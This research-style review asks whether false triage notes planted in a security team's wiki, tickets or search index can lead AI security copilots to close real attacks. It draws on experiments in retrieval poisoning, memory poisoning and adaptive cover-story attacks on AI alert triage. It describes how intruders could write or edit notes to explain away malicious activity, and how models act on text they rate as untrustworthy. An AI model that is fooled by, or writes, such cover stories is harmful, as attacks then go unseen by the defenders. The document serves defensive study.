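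If the note does reach the model, the model may also see real evidence. With five planted documents per query, Sung and colleagues' combined search still returned at least one relevant document alongside the planted ones for about 55% of queries, compared with 66% in one collection and 62% in the other when nothing was planted. The planted documents pushed out some of the real evidence but left most of it. Park and colleagues found that agents adopted false claims less often when they could also see competing evidence. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes research in which agents' cross-checking diluted the influence of a single planted page, although attackers did much better if they could get an entry into the results of every search.

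But a SOC's notes may contain nothing that contradicts the lie, because teams rarely write down which addresses do not belong to a vendor. If the intruder adds a new note, an older one with the vendor's real address might appear beside it, and an attentive reader could ask why there are two. If the intruder changes the address in the old note instead, that edit removes the only contradicting text from the page.

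The IT support system searches past tickets as well as the runbook, and each alarm's page includes an annotated history of significant related tickets. In a SOC that worked this way, the first wrongly closed ticket could be retrieved with the next alert and appear to support the note. The system's re-ranking step favours passages unlike those already chosen, which might keep near-identical tickets from taking all five places, but it probably wouldn't keep out the note itself. Sung and colleagues tested a re-ranker of the same type, with different settings, and it made no difference to how often planted documents got through.

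### What the model doesn't see

The author, age and edit history that might make an analyst doubt a note can all disappear before a copilot's model starts reading.

Splitting the page into passages is the first way a copilot can lose context. The heading, the neighbouring notes and a warning that nobody has checked the list since last year may all end up in other passages. An analyst might notice that one confident line looks out of place among a colleague's tentative notes, but the model may receive only that line.

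The index usually holds only the current text, not its history. If the intruder changes one address, the indexing program replaces the old passage, and nothing in the new one shows that it changed yesterday. The IT support team keeps its runbook in git, a version-control system that records who changed each line, but that record helps the model only if the indexing program copies it into the index. The software may also give the model all the retrieved passages in the same plain format, so a hurried ticket comment looks as official as an approved procedure.

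Designers can avoid much of this by storing the author, date and type of document with each passage and passing them to the model. According to *AI Assistant Knowledge Base*, documentation from the search and security-monitoring company Elastic, administrators who connect a collection of documents can list the fields the assistant should look at, and if they list none, it gets every field. An administrator who lists only the main text, perhaps to keep the input short, therefore withholds the author and date from the assistant.

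The system can also use source labels when ranking entries. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested an agent's long-term memory after adding 360 false entries, 1.2% of the total, all labelled as coming from an untrusted source. Without a defence, a false entry ranked first for all 120 questions, and false entries made up 20% of the text the agent retrieved. The ranking formula already had an option to favour trusted sources, but its default setting was too weak to help much. A stronger setting cut the false share to 8.8% and raised accuracy from 30% to 47.5%, still far below the 85% the agent reached with a clean memory.

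A filter that examined each entry as it arrived accepted all 360. The same filter had caught about 83% of hidden instructions in another test, which fits the earlier point that a plain false statement contains little for such filters to detect.

Ranking notes by trust relies on correct labels, so an intruder using a senior analyst's account would get that analyst's level of trust. The ranking may also hide useful notes. In one of the test collections in *Utility Under Attack*, about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. A SOC that gave less weight to junior analysts' comments would mostly be demoting honest ones.

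### What security copilots read in 2026

Microsoft and Elastic both document ways to connect a team's notes. Microsoft lets Security Copilot customers upload files or connect a searchable index, and suggests material such as wikis, investigation and response procedures, and historical data. Its sample prompts include one for finding the organisation's own steps for investigating a series of failed sign-ins. A copilot could therefore retrieve all three kinds of triage note.

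But Copilot searches the index only if the prompt mentions "Azure AI Search", the name of the service behind it, and Microsoft allows only one connected index at a time. How often Copilot finds a note there therefore depends on the analyst's habits, much as it does with an ordinary wiki. It would happen more often if a team put the phrase into a standard prompt that it ran on every alert. When Copilot does search the index, it shows the titles of the documents it used, so the analyst at least knows where to look.

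Elastic's assistant went further by letting customers connect Jira, Slack, Teams and email. Elastic suggests adding a Slack channel about ongoing incidents to give the assistant context on what the team is dealing with. Such a connection lets many more people write text that the copilot can read. An intruder who couldn't edit the wiki might still be able to post in the channel.

The assistant also had a setting called "Required knowledge", which added an entry to every message. A false entry with this setting would have an encounter rate of 100% for everyone it applied to. The intruder would need a special permission to create an entry that affected other users, because entries made by telling the assistant to remember something were private to the person who made them. Elastic has since deprecated the assistant and directs customers to its replacement, Agent Builder, which doesn't use these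 entries. A description of what a particular product reads may therefore be out of date within months.

Documentation shows only what customers can connect, and no published survey seems to count how many SOCs have copilots that search the SOC's own triage notes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the research, describes retrieval as a way to keep a model's knowledge current, but reports that none of the standard security benchmarks it examined measures triage accuracy on real alerts. Banstola and colleagues found little beyond vendors' marketing on how commercial AI assistants for SOCs work.

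Other evidence suggests that analysts are adopting copilots faster than SOCs are connecting them to triage notes. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months, in which people mainly used language models to interpret technical data and improve their writing. At the university, analysts used the copilot on almost no tickets in its first four weeks and on 47.9% in the last four. That copilot didn't retrieve triage notes, so rising use doesn't by itself mean that more copilots are reading notes an intruder might have written.

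## Do language models doubt a source less than people do?

Once a copilot has retrieved the backup-server note, the danger depends on whether it treats the note as true. Experiments don't support a simple ranking of models and people by how much they doubt a source. Recent models can usually identify the better of two sources, and they often detect a false claim when asked to look for one, but many then use the claim anyway. People forget where they read things and come to believe what they have heard often.

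A reader might resist a false note by recognising that its source is weak, noticing that the claim is false, or acting on a doubt. These abilities don't always go together. An analyst who knows a wiki is unreliable can still miss a particular lie on it, and one who suspects a lie may close the alert anyway because checking would take an hour. Researchers often measure only one of the three and call it trust or gullibility, so studies that appear to disagree may have tested different abilities.

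### How models rank sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables about an invented person, building or company. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, so nothing the models had learned in training could help them choose. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each to a different kind of source, such as a government agency or a social media user, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer.

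All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. That order is sensible if you know nothing else about the sources.

When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all the models came to prefer it to the government's, although the second copy contained nothing new. This shifted the models' preference by about 30 points on average, while putting two users' names above a single table shifted it by only about 6, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference for the government's table.

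A copilot that retrieves closed tickets along with the note may therefore give extra weight to a claim that the tickets only copied from the note. But the experiment was artificial, because the models had to pick an answer immediately without reasoning. They were also older than the models in current copilots.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of credibility, a source's track record. Two sources disagreed, and the model was told how often each had been right before. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. A model that relied on the records should have switched sides.

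When asked, most of the stronger models identified the source with the better record almost perfectly, but they varied widely in how much the record affected their choices. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, which the researchers score as an effect of 100 points. The effect was 88 points for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3 and 33 for Claude Opus 4.7. It was only 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B, even though both could identify the more reliable source.

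Whether several reports rested on independent evidence strongly affected GPT-5.4 (70 points) but barely affected GPT-6 Sol. A copilot built on GPT-5.4 might therefore give less weight to multiple tickets that all go back to one note, while one built on GPT-6 Sol might give more weight to the author's past accuracy. This is speculative, since the scenarios weren't about security.

A medical study by Omar and colleagues comes closer to the planted note because it had doctors add one piece of bad advice to genuine internal records, in this case hospital discharge notes. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also collected health myths from Reddit. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that models accepted the false advice in discharge notes in 46.1% of cases and the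 Reddit myths in 8.9%.

The advice in the two sets was not the same, so the discharge notes may have contained lies that were harder to spot. Still, the difference is large, and claiming that a senior clinician had confirmed the advice also made models more likely to accept it. GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of all the false statements, while some smaller models accepted over 60%. (Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai mentions nine models, while Dennstädt and the University of Nebraska Medical Center give 20.)

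### How people weigh a source, and lose track of it

Psychologists have studied this in people for much longer. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Americans the same articles but attributed them to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Readers at first found the trusted source more persuasive, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Those who had read the trusted source had moved back towards their earlier views, and those who had read the distrusted one had moved towards its view. Later attempts to reproduce this second change have had mixed results.

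People also adjust how much they rely on advisers based on the advisers' past performance, according to research by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) cited by Zhang, Jiang and Lu. So people can do what GPT-6 Sol did, at least when they can see the track record.

Repetition affects people too. In the illusory truth effect, people rate a statement, true or false, as truer if they have encountered it before. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on similar biases in models, cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of half a standard deviation. It also cites experiments in which repetition made people more inclined to believe statements that contradicted what they already knew.

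Knowing that a source is bad doesn't fully protect people either. Schuster and colleagues cite an experiment by Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) that separated people's memory of who had made a statement from their sense that it was familiar, and found that familiarity could outweigh the source's credibility. An analyst might therefore read the backup-server note, find it slightly unconvincing, and a month later remember only the claim that the address belongs to the vendor.

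A copilot that rereads the note for each alert can't lose track of a source in this way. Repetition affects it only through text it receives at the time, such as tickets that quote the note. The strength of that effect may depend on the model, according to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which simulated social media with language models.

According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), which reviews the earlier experiments on people, the effect does not appear if participants rate a statement's truth when they first see it. People seem to be more vulnerable when they read something for another purpose, as an analyst does when opening a wiki page to clear a ticket.

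### False claims with plausible support

Recognising a good source doesn't help much if a false claim comes with what looks like good evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such evidence could shift a model's beliefs. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn verified news articles into false claims, some blatant and some subtly distorted, and then to fabricate evidence for each claim in three roles. A planner drafted the evidence, a reviewer looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a refiner rewrote it to remove them. The reviewing and rewriting could repeat several times.

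Seven models (one of them counted twice, with and without reasoning) rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Without evidence, GPT-5 gave the subtlest claims an average of 1.94. The planner's unrefined evidence lowered that to 1.72, but the average was 3.57 after one round of refinement and 3.91 after three. The researchers reported an average rise of 93% across all models. Percentages are awkward on a scale that starts at 1, but on the subtlest claims all seven models moved from below the midpoint to above it.

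The evidence therefore worked mainly because the refiner had removed what the model could recognise as wrong. An intruder who knows the team's notes could do this by hand, and he wouldn't need much text, since a single refined item raised GPT-5's score by 85%. More reasoning didn't help. Qwen-turbo gave the subtlest claims 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reason carefully from its premises may put more effort into making false premises fit together.

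Domain experts who examined the fabricated evidence judged 89.5% of it credible, so people might have done no better than the models. The two results don't show whether people or models were easier to fool, because the experts rated the evidence and the models rated the claims it supported.

As a defence, the researchers had a second model describe the evidence's deceptive intent before the first model read the evidence. This lowered belief in the false claims by 8% to 41% on average, depending on the models. To check that the intent was detectable, they asked GPT-5 whether the evidence supported the claim, and it answered yes for about 99% of items. Honest evidence also supports its claim, so this check doesn't show that the method can distinguish deceptive evidence from honest evidence.

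Other models fail to use knowledge they have. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as how many customers a company keeps. One source supported its estimate with a margin of error far too narrow for its sample size. When asked for a statistical review of that claim on its own, the models named the flaw at least 95% of the time, but they rarely raised it when they read the claim in the thread. Across three subjects, adding impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

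Models often endorsed the source even after noticing the problem. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious and then decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight. When a model questioned the statistic on customers in its written reasoning, it still endorsed the source in roughly half to three-quarters of cases, depending on the model.

Pradhan and Goley compare this to experiments in which people rated research more highly if it contained a meaningless equation, or found a bad explanation more convincing if it mentioned neuroscience. They argue that people, unlike models, stop being impressed when a number is recognisably impossible. But they didn't test their own thread on people, so the contrast relies on older studies that used different material.

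### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act on notices they doubt. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a genuine one. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments and looked like familiar scams. The other 117 were about logistics, such as a changed schedule, place or procedure. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to do what it said, using simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

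| Model | Acted on false notices, no rating asked | Acted on false notices, after rating them | Acted on false notices it had rated 3 or lower | Acted on genuine notices, after rating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

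A low rating was therefore a poor predictor of what the model would do next. The researchers also added obvious signs of a scam to some notices without changing the request. This lowered the ratings by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only about 5 percentage points.

Asking for a rating first reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, and leaving the question out raised them by 15 points across all five. This resembles the finding that people who judge a statement when they first read it are not later affected by its repetition, though there is no reason to think the mechanism is the same. The question helped much less with logistics notices, which most resemble a planted note. Leaving it out raised harmful actions by 7 points for those notices and by 27 for notices about passwords and payments.

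These results may overstate how gullible a copilot would be, because in the main test the user told the model to act, and a model can follow that instruction without believing the notice. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. Among notices the models distrusted, the rate fell from 67% to 27%. This is closer to a copilot's job, since a SOC asks its copilot for a verdict and doesn't tell it to close the alert, though the planted note itself contains the word "Close". *When Helpfulness Backfires* found a similar gap between knowledge and compliance in medicine, where models complied with illogical requests even though they knew enough to see the flaw.

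People can have this gap too. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that psychologists distinguish between finding someone trustworthy and deciding to depend on them. An analyst at the end of a shift, for example, might find the note slightly odd and close the alert anyway. None of the field studies of analysts measured how often this happens, so there is no human figure to compare with the 27%.

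### Why an internal note is a hard case

A planted triage note gets around all three kinds of resistance. It sits on the team's own wiki, so a reader who judges by source will tend to trust it. The discharge notes suggest that models judge by source, and people who work for the organisation presumably do too.

The backup note also states a local fact. A model may have learned in training that cold milk doesn't stop internal bleeding, but it can't have learned which address a particular company's backup vendor uses. The false claims in *The Facade of Truth* conflicted with published news, and the bad margins of error broke a rule of statistics, so the models in those tests had a chance of finding the errors by reading. The backup note breaks no rule and doesn't need to contain anything that looks odd.

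The logistics notices in *Beyond Belief* are the closest match, because the models didn't have the information needed to tell whether they were true. The four open-weight models acted on 93% to 99% of them. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, even though it rated their credibility at an average of 1.70 out of 7.

These figures are less damning than they look, because a well-written false note reads just like a true one. Any reader, analyst or model, who has only the text and accepts most true notes will accept most false ones too. Rejecting both kinds wouldn't show better judgment, and since most notes in a SOC are true, it would make the notes useless.

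Only outside evidence can show whether a backup note is true, and an analyst may already have some. She might have been in the meeting where the company chose a different vendor, or know that backups finish at midnight and this transfer starts at three. A copilot can use such facts only if someone has recorded them where it can access them.

### Tests that gave people and models the same material

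The closest comparison of how people and models treat a source involved logical errors. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people and three models the same comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. A label told each participant that a human, an AI or some combination of the two had written the comments, or gave no information, but the text was the same under every label.

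People rated fallacious comments as more logical when they were labeled as written by a human, with or without AI help. These comments averaged about 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 without a label. The ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed with the label.

Whether the models did better than people depends on the measure. The models were steadier across labels, but people who saw no label were best at telling good comments from bad. People gave sound comments an average of 3.84, and without a label they rated them about 1.4 points above bad ones. The gap was about 1.2 points for Gemini and about 0.7 for the other two models. When the label said that a human had written the comments, the people's gap shrank to about 0.5.

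A wiki gives its readers a reason to trust the writer, so the experiment offers some support for the view that people are the easier target there. That support is weak because the participants were paid online volunteers judging arguments from strangers, and knowing whether a human or an AI wrote something is different from knowing that a colleague wrote it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* also cites a study with a different result, in which both people and models trusted identical text more when it was labeled as human-written.

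Other researchers have compared people with AI agents on websites that use dark patterns, design tricks that push users into choices they didn't intend to make. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), the tricks worked about a third of the time on 200 people and more than 70% of the time on agents. In *SusBench* (2025), which used different sites, tricks and agents, 29 people and five agents avoided the tricks at broadly similar rates. A misleading button also has little in common with a false sentence, since people who have seen many such buttons learn to look for the small grey link that lets them decline.

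None of these tests gave people and models the same internal document containing a false local fact. Researchers can't fill this gap by having a model play the analyst. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared models that imitated survey respondents with the real respondents and found that the models' susceptibility to misinformation only partly matched the people's.

The existing experiments show that a copilot able to describe a source as unreliable may still use it, and that the choice of model can matter more than any average difference between models and people. They don't show whether a given analyst would accept the backup-server note more or less often than a given copilot.

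### Could a tireless model be the more sceptical reader?

The evidence that models are more gullible than people is fairly good for small open-weight models and for any model that a user has told to act, but weaker for the best recent models. There is also a reasonable argument that a copilot could be more sceptical than an analyst, because it can read the whole note and check the source every time, which people don't keep up. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that people who verify labels written by models often start agreeing passively as they tire and the task becomes repetitive. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that models' judgments of trustworthiness were more consistent than people's, but also more extreme.

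The best evidence for the argument comes from Zhang, Jiang and Lu. When they added a trusted record that settled the question, all the proprietary models and several of the open ones chose correctly at least 96% of the time, including models that had ignored the sources' track records. If a copilot looked up the vendor's real addresses for every alert in a list the intruder couldn't edit, it would probably rely on the list. Even without such a record, instructing the models to follow an explicit principle for weighing evidence made the sources' track records matter more in two of the three Qwen models tested, by 39 and 47 points.

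But a model that is merely suspicious of its sources isn't checking them. Pradhan and Goley told their models to verify each source's statistics and gave them a list of the exact checks to run. Where this lowered trust in the impossible statistics, it usually lowered trust in valid ones as well. Consistency is also a risk, because a model that accepts the backup-server note once will probably accept it again.

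Kanaan and colleagues found that a simple warning about false notices cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct handling of genuine notices from 89% to 48%. If a copilot treated triage notes the same way, it would send back to analysts about half the harmless alerts that a true note could have cleared.

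## How often does a false harmless explanation make a model close a real attack?

In the closest test so far to a planted note, a single made-up harmless explanation led two Google models to close 17% and 22% of the simulated attack cases they would otherwise have left open. The explanations were in log entries, not in a team's notes, so these figures are only a starting point for estimating the effect of planted notes. Other researchers have put false text into the documents a model retrieves, with results ranging from no effect to complete success. None of them seems to have given a false triage note to a model that triages alerts.

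### Closing an alert and losing an attack

For *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale built a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. It has 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 services running on 166 machines, and it produces about 415,000 log events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as an insider misusing emergency access, and legitimate activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers dealing with an outage. Because he generated everything, he knew which events belonged to an attack.

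Detection software in the simulation combines warning signs about the same person or machine into an alert with a risk score. A language model then reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background, such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", with a confidence between 0 and 1. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. Canale ran this setup with Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, and with Gemini 4, which is slower and more expensive.

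An attack often raises several alerts, so closing one may do no lasting harm. Canale therefore counted an attack as lost only if none of its alerts reached an analyst. In the backup example, the intruder might set off one alert by sending out the data and another by logging in with a stolen account. The note about the vendor's nightly sync explains only the transfer, so an analyst could still find the intruder through the login alert.

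In the main test, 73 attacks began over a day and a half, and the detection software raised alerts for 39 of them. The other 34 never reached the model, so a planted note could not have affected them.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day, before and after triage | 32.7 → 2.7 | 32.7 → 3.3 |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed (of 59) | 31 | 21 |
| Detected attacks lost (of 39) | 17 (44%) | 12 (31%) |

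Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms and lost a large share of the attacks in doing so. The logs did contain some crude planted instructions, in about a tenth of the fields an attacker could write to, but a separate test found that such text almost never changed a verdict. The losses are therefore mostly the models' own mistakes. (The Eindhoven interns without a fixed process dismissed about the same share of attack alerts as Gemini 4, but their alerts were very different.)

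When the models judged a real attack, 56% of the events flash-lite cited and 68% of those Gemini 4 cited belonged to the attack. The models hadn't invented evidence, and they had often looked at the right events but settled on an innocent explanation on their own.

The background information mattered too. Without it, the share of all attacks that survived flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. The model used facts about what was normal for a person or service to recognise unusual activity. Triage notes provide the same kind of information, so a false one could mislead the model.

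The simulated company faces about 49 attacks a day, which is unrealistically many for 200 people. Because the model judged each alert separately, the high attack rate probably had little effect on how often the model closed an attack alert. But it makes the analysts' queue look much more useful than it would be in a real SOC, where nearly every alert left in the queue would be a false alarm.

### Instructions failed and cover stories sometimes worked

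Canale first tried fixed strings that people usually associate with prompt injection. Each was an instruction to classify the activity as benign, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, or an imitation of a software tool call. He put them in fields that an attacker can write to, such as command lines and employees' reasons for using emergency access. He then compared each case with the same case without the string.

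When half of all writable fields contained a planted string, flash-lite received one in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither model closed a case because of it. Canale then filled every writable field in the attack's own events. Flash-lite closed one case because of the text, but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none, and called the cases malicious. About 10% of verdicts changed between runs anyway, so a single extra closure is weak evidence of an effect. There is almost no innocent reason for a log to contain an instruction addressed to an AI, which may be why the planted text worked against the attacker.

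Canale next used a second model as the attacker. It wrote a short text for the fields it controlled, received only the verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. The attacker had up to eight attempts against flash-lite and up to four against Gemini 4. Canale's budget ran out after 28 cases in the Gemini 4 test. Some of the counts below are converted from his percentages.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
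|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases the attacker tried | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | not tried |

The texts that worked were cover stories. In some, the attacker cited a ticket number or claimed that another team had approved the activity, and in others made a command look like a routine health check or automated test. In one that fooled Gemini 4, the attacker described emergency access as ordinary maintenance that the security team already knew about. None of the examples Canale published contained an instruction to the model.

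The backup-server note similarly describes the activity as routine and already known to somebody. Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That warning doesn't help much against a cover story, because a model can follow it and still treat the story as true.

The figures for a single attempt are the most relevant to a planted note, since an intruder who edits a wiki usually can't see the copilot's verdict and revise the note. But they apply only to cases the model had not already closed by itself. The share of all cases that the text adds is:

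$$\text{added closures} = (1 - b) \times s$$

Here *b* is the share of attacks the model closes without any planted text, and *s* is the share of the remaining cases that the text changes. For flash-lite this is (1 − 0.41) × 0.22, or about 13%. For Gemini 4 it is (1 − 0.14) × 0.17, or about 14%. A single cover story therefore helped the attacker about equally against both models, although Gemini 4 made far fewer mistakes without it.

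The samples are small, and four closures in 24 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 36%. Gemini 4 also sometimes gives different answers to the same input, so chance might explain part of its 17%. However, three more attempts on the other 20 cases produced no closures, and they should have produced some if chance were the main cause. Gemini 4 seems to have been willing to accept a false explanation in only a few of the cases.

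Most attempts backfired, with flash-lite classifying the case as malicious in about 85% of them and Gemini 4 in 81%. File names don't normally explain who approved a program, so an explanation there looks suspicious, though it would look ordinary on a wiki.

Canale also reused the attacker's 227 texts against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that he had trained on labelled alerts from the simulation. Nobody had adapted the texts to this model, so the test resembles an intruder writing a note without knowing which copilot will read it. The texts had a modest effect. After ordinary supervised training, the model closed 28% of the cases without added text and 36% to 40% with it. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, it closed 15% without the text and 13% to 21% with it.

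That further round of training also made the model close more alerts from types of attack that Canale had left out of the training data. The share it closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%, and it rose in every reinforcement run. A team that trained a model on its own closed tickets could have a related problem. If analysts had closed some of them because of a planted note, the model would learn the false explanation as a correct answer. Canale's labels were always right, so he didn't test this.

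### What the policy gate changed

A policy gate is a set of fixed rules, outside the model, that limit which alerts the model may close. Canale's gate let the model close an alert as benign only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. All other alerts went to an analyst.

In the main test, where the attacker didn't adapt, the gate saved 14 of the 31 attack alerts that flash-lite had closed. It saved only six of the 17 lost attacks, because several of the saved alerts belonged to attacks that analysts would have seen anyway. It also added 4.6 false alarms a day. Against cover stories, the gate cut the share of cases that flash-lite closed within eight attempts from 56% to 30%. For Gemini 4, the share closed within four attempts fell from 17% to 8%, or from four cases to two.

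The gate's confidence rule is weaker than its risk score rule because a good cover story can make the model more confident. Three of the six cover stories that Canale published also passed the gate. The models he trained reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every example in their training data had that number, so the confidence rule never stopped them. The detection software produces the risk score, so a false note can't lower it just by persuading the model.

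Canale then built a complete pipeline around this idea. Its detection software links related people, accounts and machines and passes some of the risk between them, so an attack tends to raise several alerts. Rare and severe warning signs go straight to analysts, as do all alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9. Gemini 4 receives only the rest, and the gate still applies to its verdicts.

He ran the pipeline on three simulated worlds, each covering two newly generated days at the company. The detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model decided, so the other 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but all 25 attacks still reached analysts because each had another alert that stayed open. Gemini 4 also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

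Canale then fixed the design and generated three new worlds, in which the detection software found 128 attacks and Gemini 4 missed four of them. He concluded that the model's earlier perfect score was specific to the worlds it was tested on before.

Canale also tested the adaptive attacker against the pipeline. Only eight of the 25 exposed attacks had alerts containing text that the attacker could write, and Gemini 4 closed one of those without the attacker's help when he scored it again. The attacker had four rounds to hide each of the other seven and failed every time. Twice it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert from the same attack, which its text couldn't reach, stayed open. Seven failures in seven tries would not be surprising even if the true success rate were as high as a third.

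Canale's replays of the recorded verdicts help separate the causes. Without the gate, Gemini 4 would have lost four attacks on the first three worlds. Better detection made a larger difference. In one world, the same model kept 37% of all attacks behind simpler detection software and 67% behind the linked version, with the same number of false alarms.

For planted notes, the weak point is the assumption that the attacker can reach only some of the alerts. The text in Canale's test could appear only in events the attacker caused and in fields he controlled, but a wiki note can give a harmless explanation for any alert its author thinks to mention. The note about the vendor's address explains away only the transfer, while a note saying the backup server is being migrated this month and will behave oddly could also explain away the strange login and the unfamiliar program. The alerts that skip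 the model would still get through. Such a broad note might also attract more suspicion, though nobody has tested that either.

### When finding nothing counts as an all-clear

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues studied what models do when they have to find the evidence themselves. They planted no false text. They replayed four days of recorded logs into a working security search system and gave the model one alert at a time, with tools to search the surrounding activity. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

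The study used GPT-4.1 in five designs. One made a few searches and answered. Another chose each search based on the results of the last. A third ran three separate investigations and took the majority verdict. The last two reviewed their own decisions, one by criticising them and the other by writing and answering questions to check them.

All five designs missed attack alerts, from 40.4% for the simplest to 70.2% for the one with checking questions. Reviewing made the results worse, because it changed more right decisions to wrong ones than it corrected. The self-criticising design corrected 16 decisions and got 79 wrong that had been right, while the design with checking questions corrected 25 and got 132 wrong. Models asked to look again mostly reinterpreted the evidence they already had.

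The step-by-step design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts followed an investigation that found no records. An empty search shows only that the search terms matched nothing, perhaps because the model searched for the wrong thing, but the models tended to treat it as a reason to close the alert. Part of the difference may be because alerts with little surrounding activity are harder to judge. However, the searches differed between designs, and at least one design caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts.

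If a copilot already dismisses nearly every attack alert for which it finds no records, a false note can hardly raise that rate. A note could cause more additional dismissals when the copilot does find records, because the step-by-step design kept about 70% of those attack alerts open. But the note would then have to outweigh actual evidence of an attack, which is harder than supplying an explanation when there are no records.

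Canale's distinction between alerts and attacks also matters here, because missing 40% of the alerts is not the same as missing 40% of attacks. All 225 attack alerts belonged to one campaign, and 220 of them came from noisy scanning of websites, so an analyst who received even a few would have had a lead. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models might do better. However, Gemini 4 still closed 21 of the 59 attack alerts in Canale's main test, which suggests that the problem is not confined to old models.

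### A higher standard for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system in which three copies of the model have different jobs and ordinary software runs the searches. The Strategist decides what to look for and proposes a verdict. The Adversary sees the evidence and the proposal, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing information. The Judge either decides or orders another round of searching.

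The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack, and may dismiss one only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing isn't enough by itself to dismiss an alert.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other designs sent 8.5% to 14.0%. The extra work for analysts was mostly useful, since 18% of the alerts came from the attack. On 337 alerts from another scenario in the same family of datasets, where about 6% were attacks, AIDA missed one of 20. The researchers haven't yet tested it on logs from an independent SOC. Results depended heavily on the model. On a smaller sample, AIDA caught 93% of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B and only 9% with Llama 3.1 8B.

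The results don't show that giving a copilot a sceptical agent would help it resist planted notes. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all of which had been too suspicious of a harmless alert, and never stopped the Strategist from dismissing a real attack. In a test on 300 alerts without the Adversary or the Judge, the Strategist caught the same share of attacks as the full system. The improvement in catching attacks seems to come from better searching. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

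A planted note also fits AIDA's standard for dismissal well, because it looks like positive evidence that the activity was harmless. The Adversary checks whether the proposal rests on collected evidence, and the note would be part of that evidence. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting AIDA to records of approved maintenance and changes, because some alerts remain ambiguous without them. Those records would help with alerts about legitimate activity, such as the real nightly sync, but an intruder who could edit them could also supply the missing evidence.

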